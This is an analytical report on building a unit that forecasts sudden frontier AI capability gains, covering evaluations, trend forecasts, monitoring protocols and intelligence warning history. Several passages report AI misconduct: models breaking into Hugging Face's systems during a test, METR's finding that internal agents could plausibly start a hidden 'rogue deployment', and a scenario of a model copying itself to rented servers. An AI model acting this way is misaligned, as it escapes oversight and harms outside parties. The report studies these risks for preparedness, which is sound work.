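# How to organise a unit that forecasts sudden gains in frontier AI capability

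## What does a unit that forecasts sudden AI capability gains do?

An AI early-warning unit is a small group whose main job is to anticipate sudden capability gains and tell the people who can act on them. A sudden capability gain is an increase in what AI systems can do that is larger, or comes earlier, than the relevant decision-makers had planned for. The unit may be part of a government or of a company that builds frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). The organisation that funds and houses the unit is called its host.

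On this definition, a gain is sudden only relative to somebody's plans. An ability that researchers may have watched improve for a year can still be sudden for a minister whose budget assumed that nothing would change. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) similarly calls a surprise strategic only if it catches a decision-maker who is responsible for policy in that field. Its example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which shocked American policymakers in 2025 but not most AI researchers, who could follow China's progress in publications, patents and commercial activity. The paper attributes the difference to a lack of frequent contact between officials and researchers. This is an interpretation of a single case, but if it is right, a better forecast would have changed little, because researchers already had the information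 and nobody had passed it on to the policymakers.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a frontier model on a very large body of data. It then trains the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scores well. Staff test unfinished versions along the way. Once a version seems good enough, employees start to use it in their own work. Customers get it later, after more tests and added safeguards.

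The case of Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrates who learns of a new capability, and when. In early August the company spent a few days testing the model internally. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, and it published this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is a level in OpenAI's safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capability levels to safeguards. A model reaches it if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The public therefore learned of the finding at most days after the developer did. Testing with government agencies had not yet taken place, though OpenAI wrote that it would work with them on it. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*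 (2026) confirmed the level on 1 September.

A unit that promises to warn "before release" has to say which release it means, because developers may give different groups access at different times or to different versions of a model. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported on 3 September that OpenAI would give the model to selected organisations first and to paying users and software developers in the following days, while keeping its strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued one new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for the general public, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

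Gains can surprise the developer too, because its schedule doesn't include abilities that nobody set out to build. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, went into internal use on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's tests, described a "striking leap" in its benchmark scores. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for its cyber abilities, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

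A model can even affect outsiders before its developer knows what it has done. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cyber skills. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, Fortune (2026) reported, and one of the models that played a key part was unreleased. An early-warning unit therefore has to watch training and internal use as well as launches.

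### Warning, forecasting, evaluation and incident response

A warning is a message meant to make a named decision-maker consider acting before the evidence is complete. Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from military and foreign intelligence. The fullest recent attempt to organise it is Johnathan Proctor's monograph *The Warning Renaissance* (2024), written at the US National Intelligence University while he was on the staff of the Joint Chiefs' intelligence directorate. Proctor reviewed the literature on warning, consulted practitioners, and sorted the recurring ideas. The result is a careful account of how intelligence officers understand their job, but he did not measure whether offices that follow it warn better. He was also writing about threats to states, so applying his account to AI developers is an extrapolation.

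A forecast attaches a probability to a precisely stated future event, such as a 10 per cent chance that by next July some model will meet OpenAI's definition of Critical in biology. The forecaster's work ends when the date passes and somebody scores the forecast. A warner must also get the message to someone with authority and persuade them to take the matter up. Proctor's minimum condition for success is a distinct decision point. He also wants warners to think about what is possible, whereas most analysts look for what is most likely. This need not be alarmist, because a less likely gain can carry a larger expected loss. Suppose one gain has a 10 per cent chance of arriving and would do 100 units of damage to an unprepared host, and another has an 80 per cent chance and would do 5. The expected losses are 10 units and 4. A forecaster asked what will probably happen would name the second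 gain, but a warner who gets only one meeting with the minister should use it to discuss the first.

Capability evaluation means testing what a model can do, often whether it has some dangerous ability, so it can only begin once someone has the model. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model writes attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second set of tasks from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. OpenAI reports that Astra did much better on these than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. These results are strong evidence of what Astra could do in the summer of 2026, but they are little help in predicting when the next such gain will come, and a test with a perfect score can no longer register further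 improvement. An early-warning unit can use evaluation results as indicators, which are observable signs, chosen in advance, that a gain is becoming more likely.

Incident response starts once something has gone wrong. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. An early-warning unit would have had a chance to warn people before the break-in, and afterwards it can help explain what everyone missed.

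### Proctor's four functions

Proctor divides warning by how people experience surprise. They may not have known that a threat existed, or may have misjudged how close it was. They may have followed it but got the timing wrong, or been surprised by the details at the last moment. There may also have been a warning that nobody took in.

Exploratory warning deals with unknown and underrated threats. Its practitioners scan widely, sort what they find and help leaders decide where to put money and attention. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, did something like this before the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025. He asked what the US government would do if a leading laboratory announced a model that could produce, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1 per cent (Washington Times, 2025). Mitre put no probability on this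 scenario, but he wanted the senators to notice that they had no plan for it.

Transition warning begins once an organisation has picked a threat to follow. Analysts write down several paths by which the threat might arrive, choose indicators for each, and watch them, so that leaders know when to put their plans into effect. OpenAI's cyber capability levels can serve this purpose. The company published its framework in December 2023, first treated a model as "High" in February 2026 and raised the possibility of "Critical" in August. Anyone who relied on the levels alone would have had two signals in six months. Proctor warns that analysts will seem to have stopped watching if they report only when a threshold is crossed, but that readers will stop listening if they report every small shift. The levels also give late warning, because a developer usually learns that a model has reached a level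 by testing a model that is already there. Earlier indicators, such as partial success on the same tasks by smaller models, would give more time but less certainty.

Dynamic warning happens during a crisis, when people need speed and detail more than analysis. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a working example in which automated monitors watch models during training and testing. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting concerning activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models. Dynamic warning is similar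 to incident response, and in practice the same people may do both.

Explicit warning runs alongside the other three. It means getting the message to someone who can act, in terms they understand, often through an adviser they already trust. OpenAI's post of 7 August was explicit, but it was addressed to "the public and the safety and security communities", which is nearly everyone. Proctor accepts broadcasts, but his ideal is a message built around a particular decision-maker and that person's options. For AI, the unit might write to the official in charge of a country's power grid, explaining what a new model can probably do, by what date outsiders may have it, and what the official has to decide this week. The DeepSeek shock looks like a failure of explicit warning.

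### How early is early enough?

Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it concerns. Proctor requires that a warning leave people time to take it in and to decide whether and how to act. One can write this as a condition:

*lead time > time to decide + time to act*

The inequality implies that the same message can be timely for one reader and too late for another. For a company worried about what customers might do with Astra, the event was the start of release on 3 September, so OpenAI's post gave it 27 days of lead time. If that company needed three days to agree on a plan and two weeks to repair its most exposed systems, it had ten days to spare. A regulator that takes six months to write a rule could not have written one before the release. For OpenAI's own security staff, the event was the arrival of such a model on the company's machines, which had already happened when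 the test results came back. Their lead time was zero or less, which helps explain why the company had to pause work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

Proctor points out that early warnings are ambiguous and so less likely to prompt action, while warnings certain enough to prompt it tend to come when little time remains. In terms of the inequality, a longer lead time often brings a longer time to decide, because the recipient asks for more evidence. It may be easier to shorten the time needed to decide and respond. A host can do most of its deciding before the crisis by agreeing on triggers, which are results that set off a stated response. It can also rehearse the response. OpenAI's half-hour rule is an example of a response agreed in advance, since staff who cannot settle the question pause by default. But OpenAI has described only how the rule should work,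 not how it has performed, and stopping one suspicious process is a much smaller step than changing a national policy.

A warning is a hit if the event follows and a false alarm if it doesn't. An event that comes without a warning is a miss. These labels mean little unless someone has defined the event and its deadline in advance. OpenAI's statement about Astra was a hit if the event was the formal designation in September, although OpenAI both issued the warning and judged the outcome. DeepSeek's R1 was a miss for American policymakers, however much researchers knew. Anthropic had something close to a false alarm. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the company's account of the first weeks of internal use, when several claims circulated that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The claims did not hold up, so a unit that had passed them straight to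 the board would have raised a false alarm.

A warning that leads a developer to stop a training run can look like a false alarm, because the predicted gain may then never arrive. Anyone who scores the unit's warnings, or decides how many false alarms its host should tolerate, has to allow for this.

### Who does this work now, and what a founder has to choose

Several kinds of body already do part of the job. Preparedness teams at the laboratories test their own models and apply the company's safety framework. Government AI institutes test models, largely with the developers' cooperation, and advise ministers and officials. Outside evaluators examine models on behalf of neither the laboratories nor governments. One of them, METR, got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside such companies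 plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. Forecasting groups publish probabilities for AI milestones. Few of these bodies are called an "early-warning unit", but that need not matter. Proctor thinks an organisation can do without a dedicated warning office if it has made someone responsible for each of the four functions, though people with experience of such offices disagree among themselves about this.

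A host that wants a unit has to decide, among other things, how independent and senior it should be and who should staff it. Independence determines whether people who would lose money or reputation because of a warning can soften it or hold it back. Seniority matters because each layer of management between the forecaster and the decision-maker delays the decision and may change the message. The staff need technical knowledge to interpret ambiguous test results, but judging probabilities and persuading a minister are separate skills that the unit also needs.

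The last is incentives. Proctor cites Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who have written about experts whose warnings were ignored. They observe that if the disaster does not come, people ridicule the expert, and perhaps even more the leader who believed the expert. Forecasters who expect ridicule have good reason to wait for one more test result before giving a warning, which shortens the lead time.

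## Can sudden capability gains be foreseen?

Forecasters have had some success predicting the overall pace of AI progress, though they have underestimated it more often than they have overestimated it. They have been much worse at predicting which abilities would appear next. An early-warning unit can track an ability that improves steadily until it becomes dangerous, but a gain from a new training method may come without earlier signs. Some apparent gains come from a change in the test.

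### Steady progress that crosses a threshold

Suppose a model must complete 32 steps to attack a computer network. If it succeeds at each step independently with probability *p*, it completes the attack with probability *p*³². At 90 per cent per step, the model completes about 3 per cent of its attempts. At 95 per cent it completes 19 per cent, and at 98 per cent it completes 52 per cent. Forecasters who count the steps completed can see the improvement before it appears as a sudden jump in completed attacks.

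The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a test of this length. "The Last Ones", one of its cyber ranges (simulated networks), is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's chart of how many steps each model completes, which shows newer models getting further than older ones. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10. The arithmetic above is only an illustration, because real steps aren't independent or equally hard, but it shows why a unit should ask for partial scores as well as passes.

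The same effect may account for some of the "emergent" abilities reported in larger models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for RAND, cites work in which sharp jumps became smooth improvements once researchers measured the probability the model gave to the right answer, instead of scoring answers as right or wrong. Language models drafted most of the review, with people directing, checking and revising, so it is better used as a guide to the literature than as an authority. Forecasting is still difficult when the curve is smooth, because forecasters have to choose the right measure in advance and know how high a score would be cause for concern.

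### Breaks in the trend

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress sped up at around that time. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best score accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40 per cent in October 2024. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half its attempts. Epoch AI calculates that the top index score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

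The April date is five months before the first reasoning models came out, so those models may not fully explain the break, although nobody can date such a break very exactly. Training compute, the computing power used to build a model, is one of the most popular indicators among forecasters, but it would have missed this one. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the improvements of 2025 came largely without larger training runs. A warning unit that watched only data centres and chip orders would have had no particular reason to expect faster progress.

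### Jumps made by the test

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent. On 3 September, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The two September scores differ because the foundation ran the model in two harnesses. A harness is the software that presents the task to a model, passes on its actions and manages what it can still see of its earlier work. The foundation considers its standard harness, in which the model scored 62.7 per cent, the fair way to compare models. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. So about 62 of the 99 points that Astra seems to have gained on the March models came from a better model,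 and the other 37 came from the change of harness.

The 62 points look like a true break, since the best score went from almost nothing to nearly two-thirds in under six months. It is hard to be sure, because earlier models may have been getting closer without solving anything, and a test on which every model scores near zero can't show that progress. The other 37 points matter too, because anyone with the right harness gets the extra performance without a new training run. A gain of this kind could therefore come at any time from a model that has been on sale for months.

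Token budgets have a similar effect. A token is a short piece of text, and the budget limits how much a model can read and write while it works. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study in which the firm Lyptus Research compared models with the working times of ten security professionals. With a budget of two million tokens, the best models could do tasks that take an expert about three hours. A larger budget raised the result for one of these models from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Lyptus puts the recent doubling time for this measure at 5.7 months, so the larger budget increased the result by as much as about ten months of progress at that rate. A unit comparing scores from different years therefore has to check that the tests used the same harness and budget. It should also ask for a second result with a much larger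 budget, because a well-funded attacker won't be limited to two million tokens.

### AISI's cyber forecasts

The best-documented case of a public body trying to measure the trend, and being overtaken by it, is AISI's work on cyber ability. AISI estimates how long a task, again in human working time, a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. If this length is *H₀* today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

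*H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)*

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI models can handle was doubling every 8 months. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology published that figure the next month in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026 AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months. At the November rate, models would take about 27 months to handle tasks ten times as long, and at the February rate about 16. If the February estimate is right, a department that had planned around the November one has about 11 fewer months to prepare.

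The February estimate didn't last either. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, but that it was unclear whether this was a new, faster trend. AISI couldn't settle the question with its existing tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that both models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The longest task would take a human 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, and without the token limit the success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

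AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that a model had solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), which also reported that the speed of progress had caught the institute off guard. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

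The test had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Building the range took longer than one doubling at the February rate. Anyone who designs a test to challenge today's models will probably finish it after those models are out of date, so even a body that only evaluates models needs to forecast what future models will be able to do.

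AISI estimated a past rate and attached no probability to its continuing, so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast in the strict sense. In May it warned that its evidence could not show how the rate would change or when AI would reach a given threshold. But a reader who needed a planning date would have extrapolated from that rate anyway, and would have been late three times in about a year.

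### Other forecasts, slow and fast

Progress in software work also exceeded expectations. METR originally estimated in March 2025 that its time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon was about 40 minutes in January 2025, so on that trend it should have reached 80 minutes by August. Bengio and colleagues report that it was over two hours by then, which implies a doubling time of less than four and a half months.

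Experts who forecast by judgement have also mostly been slow. Sarma and colleagues compare two surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most human work, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the site uses an easier definition than most. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median member of its standing expert panel on AI is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's members also disagree a good deal. When the institute asked them in 2025 about the chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems by 2040, a quarter of them gave 81 per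 cent and another quarter gave 30 per cent.

Nobody can yet score the predicted AGI dates, since AGI hasn't arrived. The researchers' change of mind shows only that they now think their earlier dates were too late. The RAND review also cites an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' dates looked just like those from non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. That is a good reason for a warning unit to forecast events that will resolve within a year or two rather than AGI dates.

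*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It described AI systems that learn to write software with full autonomy in 2027 and use this ability to speed up their own development. At the end of 2025 the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, judged that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. The group's new model put fully autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, a delay of about three years, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported. Kokotajlo pointed out that his group had thought 2027 was early even when they published. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier. Each revision may have been reasonable, but a minister who had tied a budget to the group's central date would have had to rewrite it twice in five months. Sarma and colleagues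 think the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little in practice to decision-makers, because either date is far earlier than most experts expected five years ago. This seems right when the decision is whether to prepare at all, but not when a regulator has to choose between recruiting staff this year and in 2028.

Extending a simple trend line would have worked well in 2026. By the end of 2025, Epoch AI could see that the top score on its index was rising by about 15 points a year. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 that November. Extending the line by nine and a half months gives 166 for the beginning of September, and Astra scored 167 when it came out that month. This calculation was made afterwards, and the method would have failed in 2024, when the slope changed. But it suggests that general ability rose at a fairly steady pace in the same months that cyber scores left their trend and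 ARC-AGI-3 scores went from almost zero to 62.7 per cent. A steady average can hide large jumps in particular skills, and the unit's readers have to deal with those jumps.

These cases aren't a fair sample, since journalists and researchers write more about forecasts that went wrong than about ones that came true. They still support the practical rule that a unit should tell its host both when a gain would come if the trend holds and how much earlier it could plausibly come.

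### OpenAI's perplexity series

In late 2026 OpenAI published a new candidate for an early indicator. It applies to the base model, which is the result of the first stage of training (pretraining), when the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Log-perplexity measures how badly the base model predicts text it hasn't seen before:

*L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token, given the tokens before it)*

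where *N* is the number of tokens in the test text. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent on (geometric) average, and 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports how the company's models scored on its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year, and Pachocki writes that "groundbreaking results" began once it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. He expects more abilities of this importance at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

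This forecast is unusual because it gives a position on a scale without a date or an event. It would help a unit decide when to pay closer attention, but it wouldn't let the unit tell a power company or a hospital what to fix. Pachocki himself says it was not clear beforehand that particular abilities would appear at particular scores. His evidence is one company's sequence of models, in which nearly everything improved together, so the fall in perplexity may have accompanied the new abilities without explaining them.

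The AI commentator Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning. Someone who watched only perplexity would therefore have missed the break of 2024, as would someone who watched only training compute. OpenAI accepts that the measure doesn't capture gains from reasoning. Zvi also reports a worry that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement error, which he doubts but can't rule out because there is little test text.

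Comparing companies is harder still, because developers use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could report a comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use the test set. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits tied to the measure but has not proposed a first limit or a date.

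Despite these faults, perplexity has one advantage over most tests, since a developer can measure it before the later training that turns a base model into a product. OpenAI's graph already includes an internal model beyond GPT-6.2, which has a lower score still. Outsiders rarely get figures for unreleased models, so whether a unit can rely on them depends on what the laboratories choose to show it.

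### How much notice each signal gives

The lead times below are rough inferences from the cases in this section and from the release of Astra. None of them comes from a systematic study.

| Signal | Likely lead time | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and computing power | Years | Better methods, such as reasoning; which abilities will appear |
| Trends in task length, partial scores on hard tests | Several months to two years | A change of pace; anything the tests leave out |
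| Base-model perplexity | Probably months | Gains from later training; which abilities will appear |
| Tests of a finished model | Days to weeks before release | Abilities nobody tests for; better harnesses after release |

Sarma and colleagues rate computing power and investment as highly robust signals, and predictions of specific years as weak ones. They call a signal robust when its sources are consistent and independent of each other, whether or not it has predicted anything correctly. The signals with the longest lead times are the vaguest, so a unit can use them to argue for more staff or secure equipment but not to tell a bank which system to repair.

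A unit with no access to unreleased models can still give useful warnings about what comes after release. Lyptus found that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed models by 5.7 months in offensive cyber ability. If that gap holds and a closed model passes a test of that ability in December, any criminal with enough computing power may have a model that can do the same by the following June. The forecaster only has to predict that others will copy something that already exists, which is much easier than predicting an invention. However, the gap could narrow, and somebody could steal a closed model or release it early.

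### Should institutions prepare for any jump instead?

Given this record, a host might reasonably spend its money on being ready for anything. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue for something close to this. They describe current government practice as "predict-then-act", in which officials rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the worst of them. The UK, for example, prepared for pandemic influenza, which was at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as they did with COVID-19. The method also tends to leave out new risks. The UK's national assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away, or that officials think are less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year.

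Capability-based planning, which defence and emergency planners already use, starts from what a government must be able to do, so "capability" here means the government's and not the AI's. The planners first collect a wide range of scenarios. In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues used four classes of scenario: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They chose eight scenarios in each class, one for every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended. For each scenario, they asked whether each possible government action, such as containing a model that is already in use, would apply, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They then scored the action's effectiveness and side effects. An action that helps in many scenarios and does little harm in any of them is worth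 preparing whatever the forecasters predict.

In one of their examples, an unreleased frontier model copies itself to rented computers. Officials can find out who would notice, which agency would be in charge and whether anyone has the legal power to make the cloud company shut the machines down, all without estimating how likely the scenario is. If nobody can answer, the officials have found a gap they can fix this month.

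In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules the team tried. If this held up, a government could start work before its experts agreed on the odds. But the team did the ratings themselves, and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. They call the results preliminary and offer them as a demonstration of the method.

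The case against forecasting is therefore serious, but a unit is still needed. Mengesha and colleagues favour "monitor-and-adapt", in which planners revisit their decisions whenever conditions cross signposts that they agreed on earlier. Dutch flood planners and financial supervisors work this way. Somebody has to choose the signposts, check them and report when one has been passed. If-then commitments, which are triggers that a developer sets for itself, require the same work. The developer doesn't have to predict when a model will reach the threshold, but it can only keep the commitment if someone tests the model soon enough and is willing to say that it has reached the threshold.

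Planners also need forecasts because money and time are limited. The method produces a list of capabilities far longer than any government could afford, and most of those in the pilot would not be ready in time without specific preparation. A government that can afford five of them this year has to decide which can wait, and that depends partly on which crisis is likely to come first. Mengesha and colleagues prefer not to give some scenarios more weight than others, but they let planners do so. Those weights are forecasts, and it is better for someone to make them openly than to leave them to officials' unstated judgements.

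Sarma and colleagues reach a similar compromise from the forecasting side. They advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want concrete triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. They think annual reviews will be too slow if major gains come in the late 2020s. AISI's estimate of the cyber trend went out of date twice between one November and the following May, which supports their view.

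A watch list also needs room for capabilities nobody expected. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency and two other federal bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and several large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption. Zvi wrote that the details were unclear, but he took it as a reminder that AI will gain abilities people had not been considering. A unit that watches only the signposts it agreed on last year would probably have had nothing to say about this. Its host would have had to rely on general preparations, such as knowing who can order an urgent software change and how quickly they can reach the people who would make it.

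## What did intelligence agencies learn from running warning offices?

The United States ran dedicated warning offices from the early 1950s until 2011. It reorganised them several times, usually because critics thought the existing office was too timid, understaffed or too narrow in what it watched. After 1973, Israel's military intelligence set up a small department to argue against the prevailing assessment. The history of these bodies is the longest record of how warning offices work and decline, but an AI early-warning unit can use it only by analogy, because they all watched foreign governments and armed groups.

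### The Watch Committee

By January 1950 the US Army had decided that an informal network of officers who compared notes on Soviet intentions was not enough. It asked the other agencies to reconsider a State Department proposal for a standing Watch Committee. The committee was at work by August 1953, when its members visited Air Defense Command. In a memo dated the second day of the visit, *Need for a World-wide Indications System* (1953), the command's staff reminded them of air defence's "extreme dependence" on adequate warning of war.

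According to the CIA's *Monitoring of War Indicators*, the committee's members were generals and senior colonels from the main intelligence agencies. Its chairman was deputy to the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and coordinated the other agencies. The committee met weekly in normal times and perhaps daily in a crisis. A permanent staff of 25 officers, many of them colonels, did the everyday work at the National Indications Center.

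CIA's *Watchman for All Seasons* explains that the committee looked for preparations for an imminent attack on the United States, its forces abroad or its allies. For most of its existence it watched mainly the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Other analysts covered the whole world and tried to work out what an enemy intended, while the warning analysts had to keep the worst case in mind and sometimes argue for it.

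CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975) records that one study after another had found fault with the committee, despite its high rank, but that it "had never really changed its way of doing business". Critics particularly disliked its "least common denominator" approach. Several agencies had to agree on each report, and a text that everyone can accept tends to leave out an alarming interpretation held by only one of them.

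A new round of studies that began in late 1972 led to a critical CIA report in 1974. Officers who had taken part in the committee's work still wanted a common warning body, chiefly to prod the agencies' own offices. They wanted it to focus on direct threats, especially from the Soviet Union and China. They also wanted its staff moved closer to the analysts and communications it relied on, and an oversight group to check its work.

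### The Strategic Warning Staff

The replacement began work on 3 March 1975, according to CIA's *Director of Central Intelligence Directive No. 1/5 Strategic Warning* (1975), though a CIA memo written six years later gives the year as 1974. The directive created a Special Assistant for Strategic Warning, who advised the Director of Central Intelligence, and a Strategic Warning Staff to support the Special Assistant. The first Special Assistant was a major general who already held a senior post at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). His deputy, a CIA officer, ran the staff from the Pentagon, next to the military's intelligence centre.

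The plan provided for ten analysts, compared with 25 at the old centre. The CIA, the DIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were to send two each, and the Army, Navy, Air Force and State Department one each. But the staff had better access to senior officials. It normally sent a warning notice to the Director, who told the President. If time was short, the Special Assistant could write directly to the President and the National Security Council, with a copy to the Director.

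The planners also tried to fix the lowest-common-denominator problem by letting the staff publish its own interpretation. It would still ask the agencies for contributions and note any major disagreement. It would report monthly, because the planners feared that a weekly report would repeat the problems of the old one. They also agreed, as CIA recorded in a planning memo, that after raising an alarm the staff should say when it was over, even if readers had probably heard already. Without such notices, readers have to guess which old warnings still apply.

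Five years later an official in the national warning office wrote that the staff was "floundering". CIA's *The Strategic Warning Staff* (1980) reports that six people remained, including the director. The State Department had no representative and the Navy's post was empty. The Army expected to need about six months to fill its own post, and the Marine Corps had withdrawn its support when its officer left. The NSA said it was trying to replace one of its people, but somebody there had admitted privately that it had no intention of doing so.

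The directive had required the agencies to supply full-time, senior staff, so the problem wasn't a missing rule. The memo doesn't explain it, but a likely reason is that an agency that lends a good analyst is the only one to lose that analyst's work, while every agency shares the benefit. An agency loses little by sending nobody, particularly if the office borrowing staff can't punish it.

The staff was also watching the wrong places. CIA's *Strategic Warning Staff* (1981), a review by officials from several agencies, counted the alert memoranda, then the main form of national warning. Of the 31 issued since October 1978, 24 concerned areas in which the staff had done little or nothing. These included memoranda on possible crises in Iran, Pakistan, Nicaragua and El Salvador. The reviewers recommended abolishing the staff as a separate body and giving its job to a larger team at CIA headquarters.

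This reversed much of the advice of 1974. The earlier critics had wanted the warning staff to concentrate on the Soviet Union and China, and the planners had then put it in the Pentagon to be near the information it needed. By 1981 critics thought the focus was too narrow. They also objected to the location, because the people responsible for warning now worked at CIA headquarters and had to reach the staff by secure telephone or shuttle bus. Both sets of critics may have been right when they wrote. An AI unit whose charter names the two abilities that worry its host this year could become obsolete in the same way.

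### The National Intelligence Officer for Warning

The larger team was to work for the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, a post that the Director of Central Intelligence had created in October 1978. The other national intelligence officers each covered a region or subject for all the agencies, while the warning officer was to be the single person accountable for warning at the national level. He watched for disagreements between agencies that might call for an alert and recommended warnings to the Director. He also chaired a working group on warning and supervised the Strategic Warning Staff. Like the Special Assistant before him, he could write directly to the President in an emergency.

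The warning officer was supposed to rely on existing organisations as far as possible. The regional officers remained responsible for warning in their own fields and had to review possible dangers with the agencies at least once a month. CIA reviewers called the warning officer the agencies' "conscience". He had a staff of two. One of them kept up with finished reports but had no time to read the raw messages behind them, according to the 1980 memo. The office could therefore question whether a colleague's conclusion was too reassuring, but it was poorly placed to find evidence that contradicted it.

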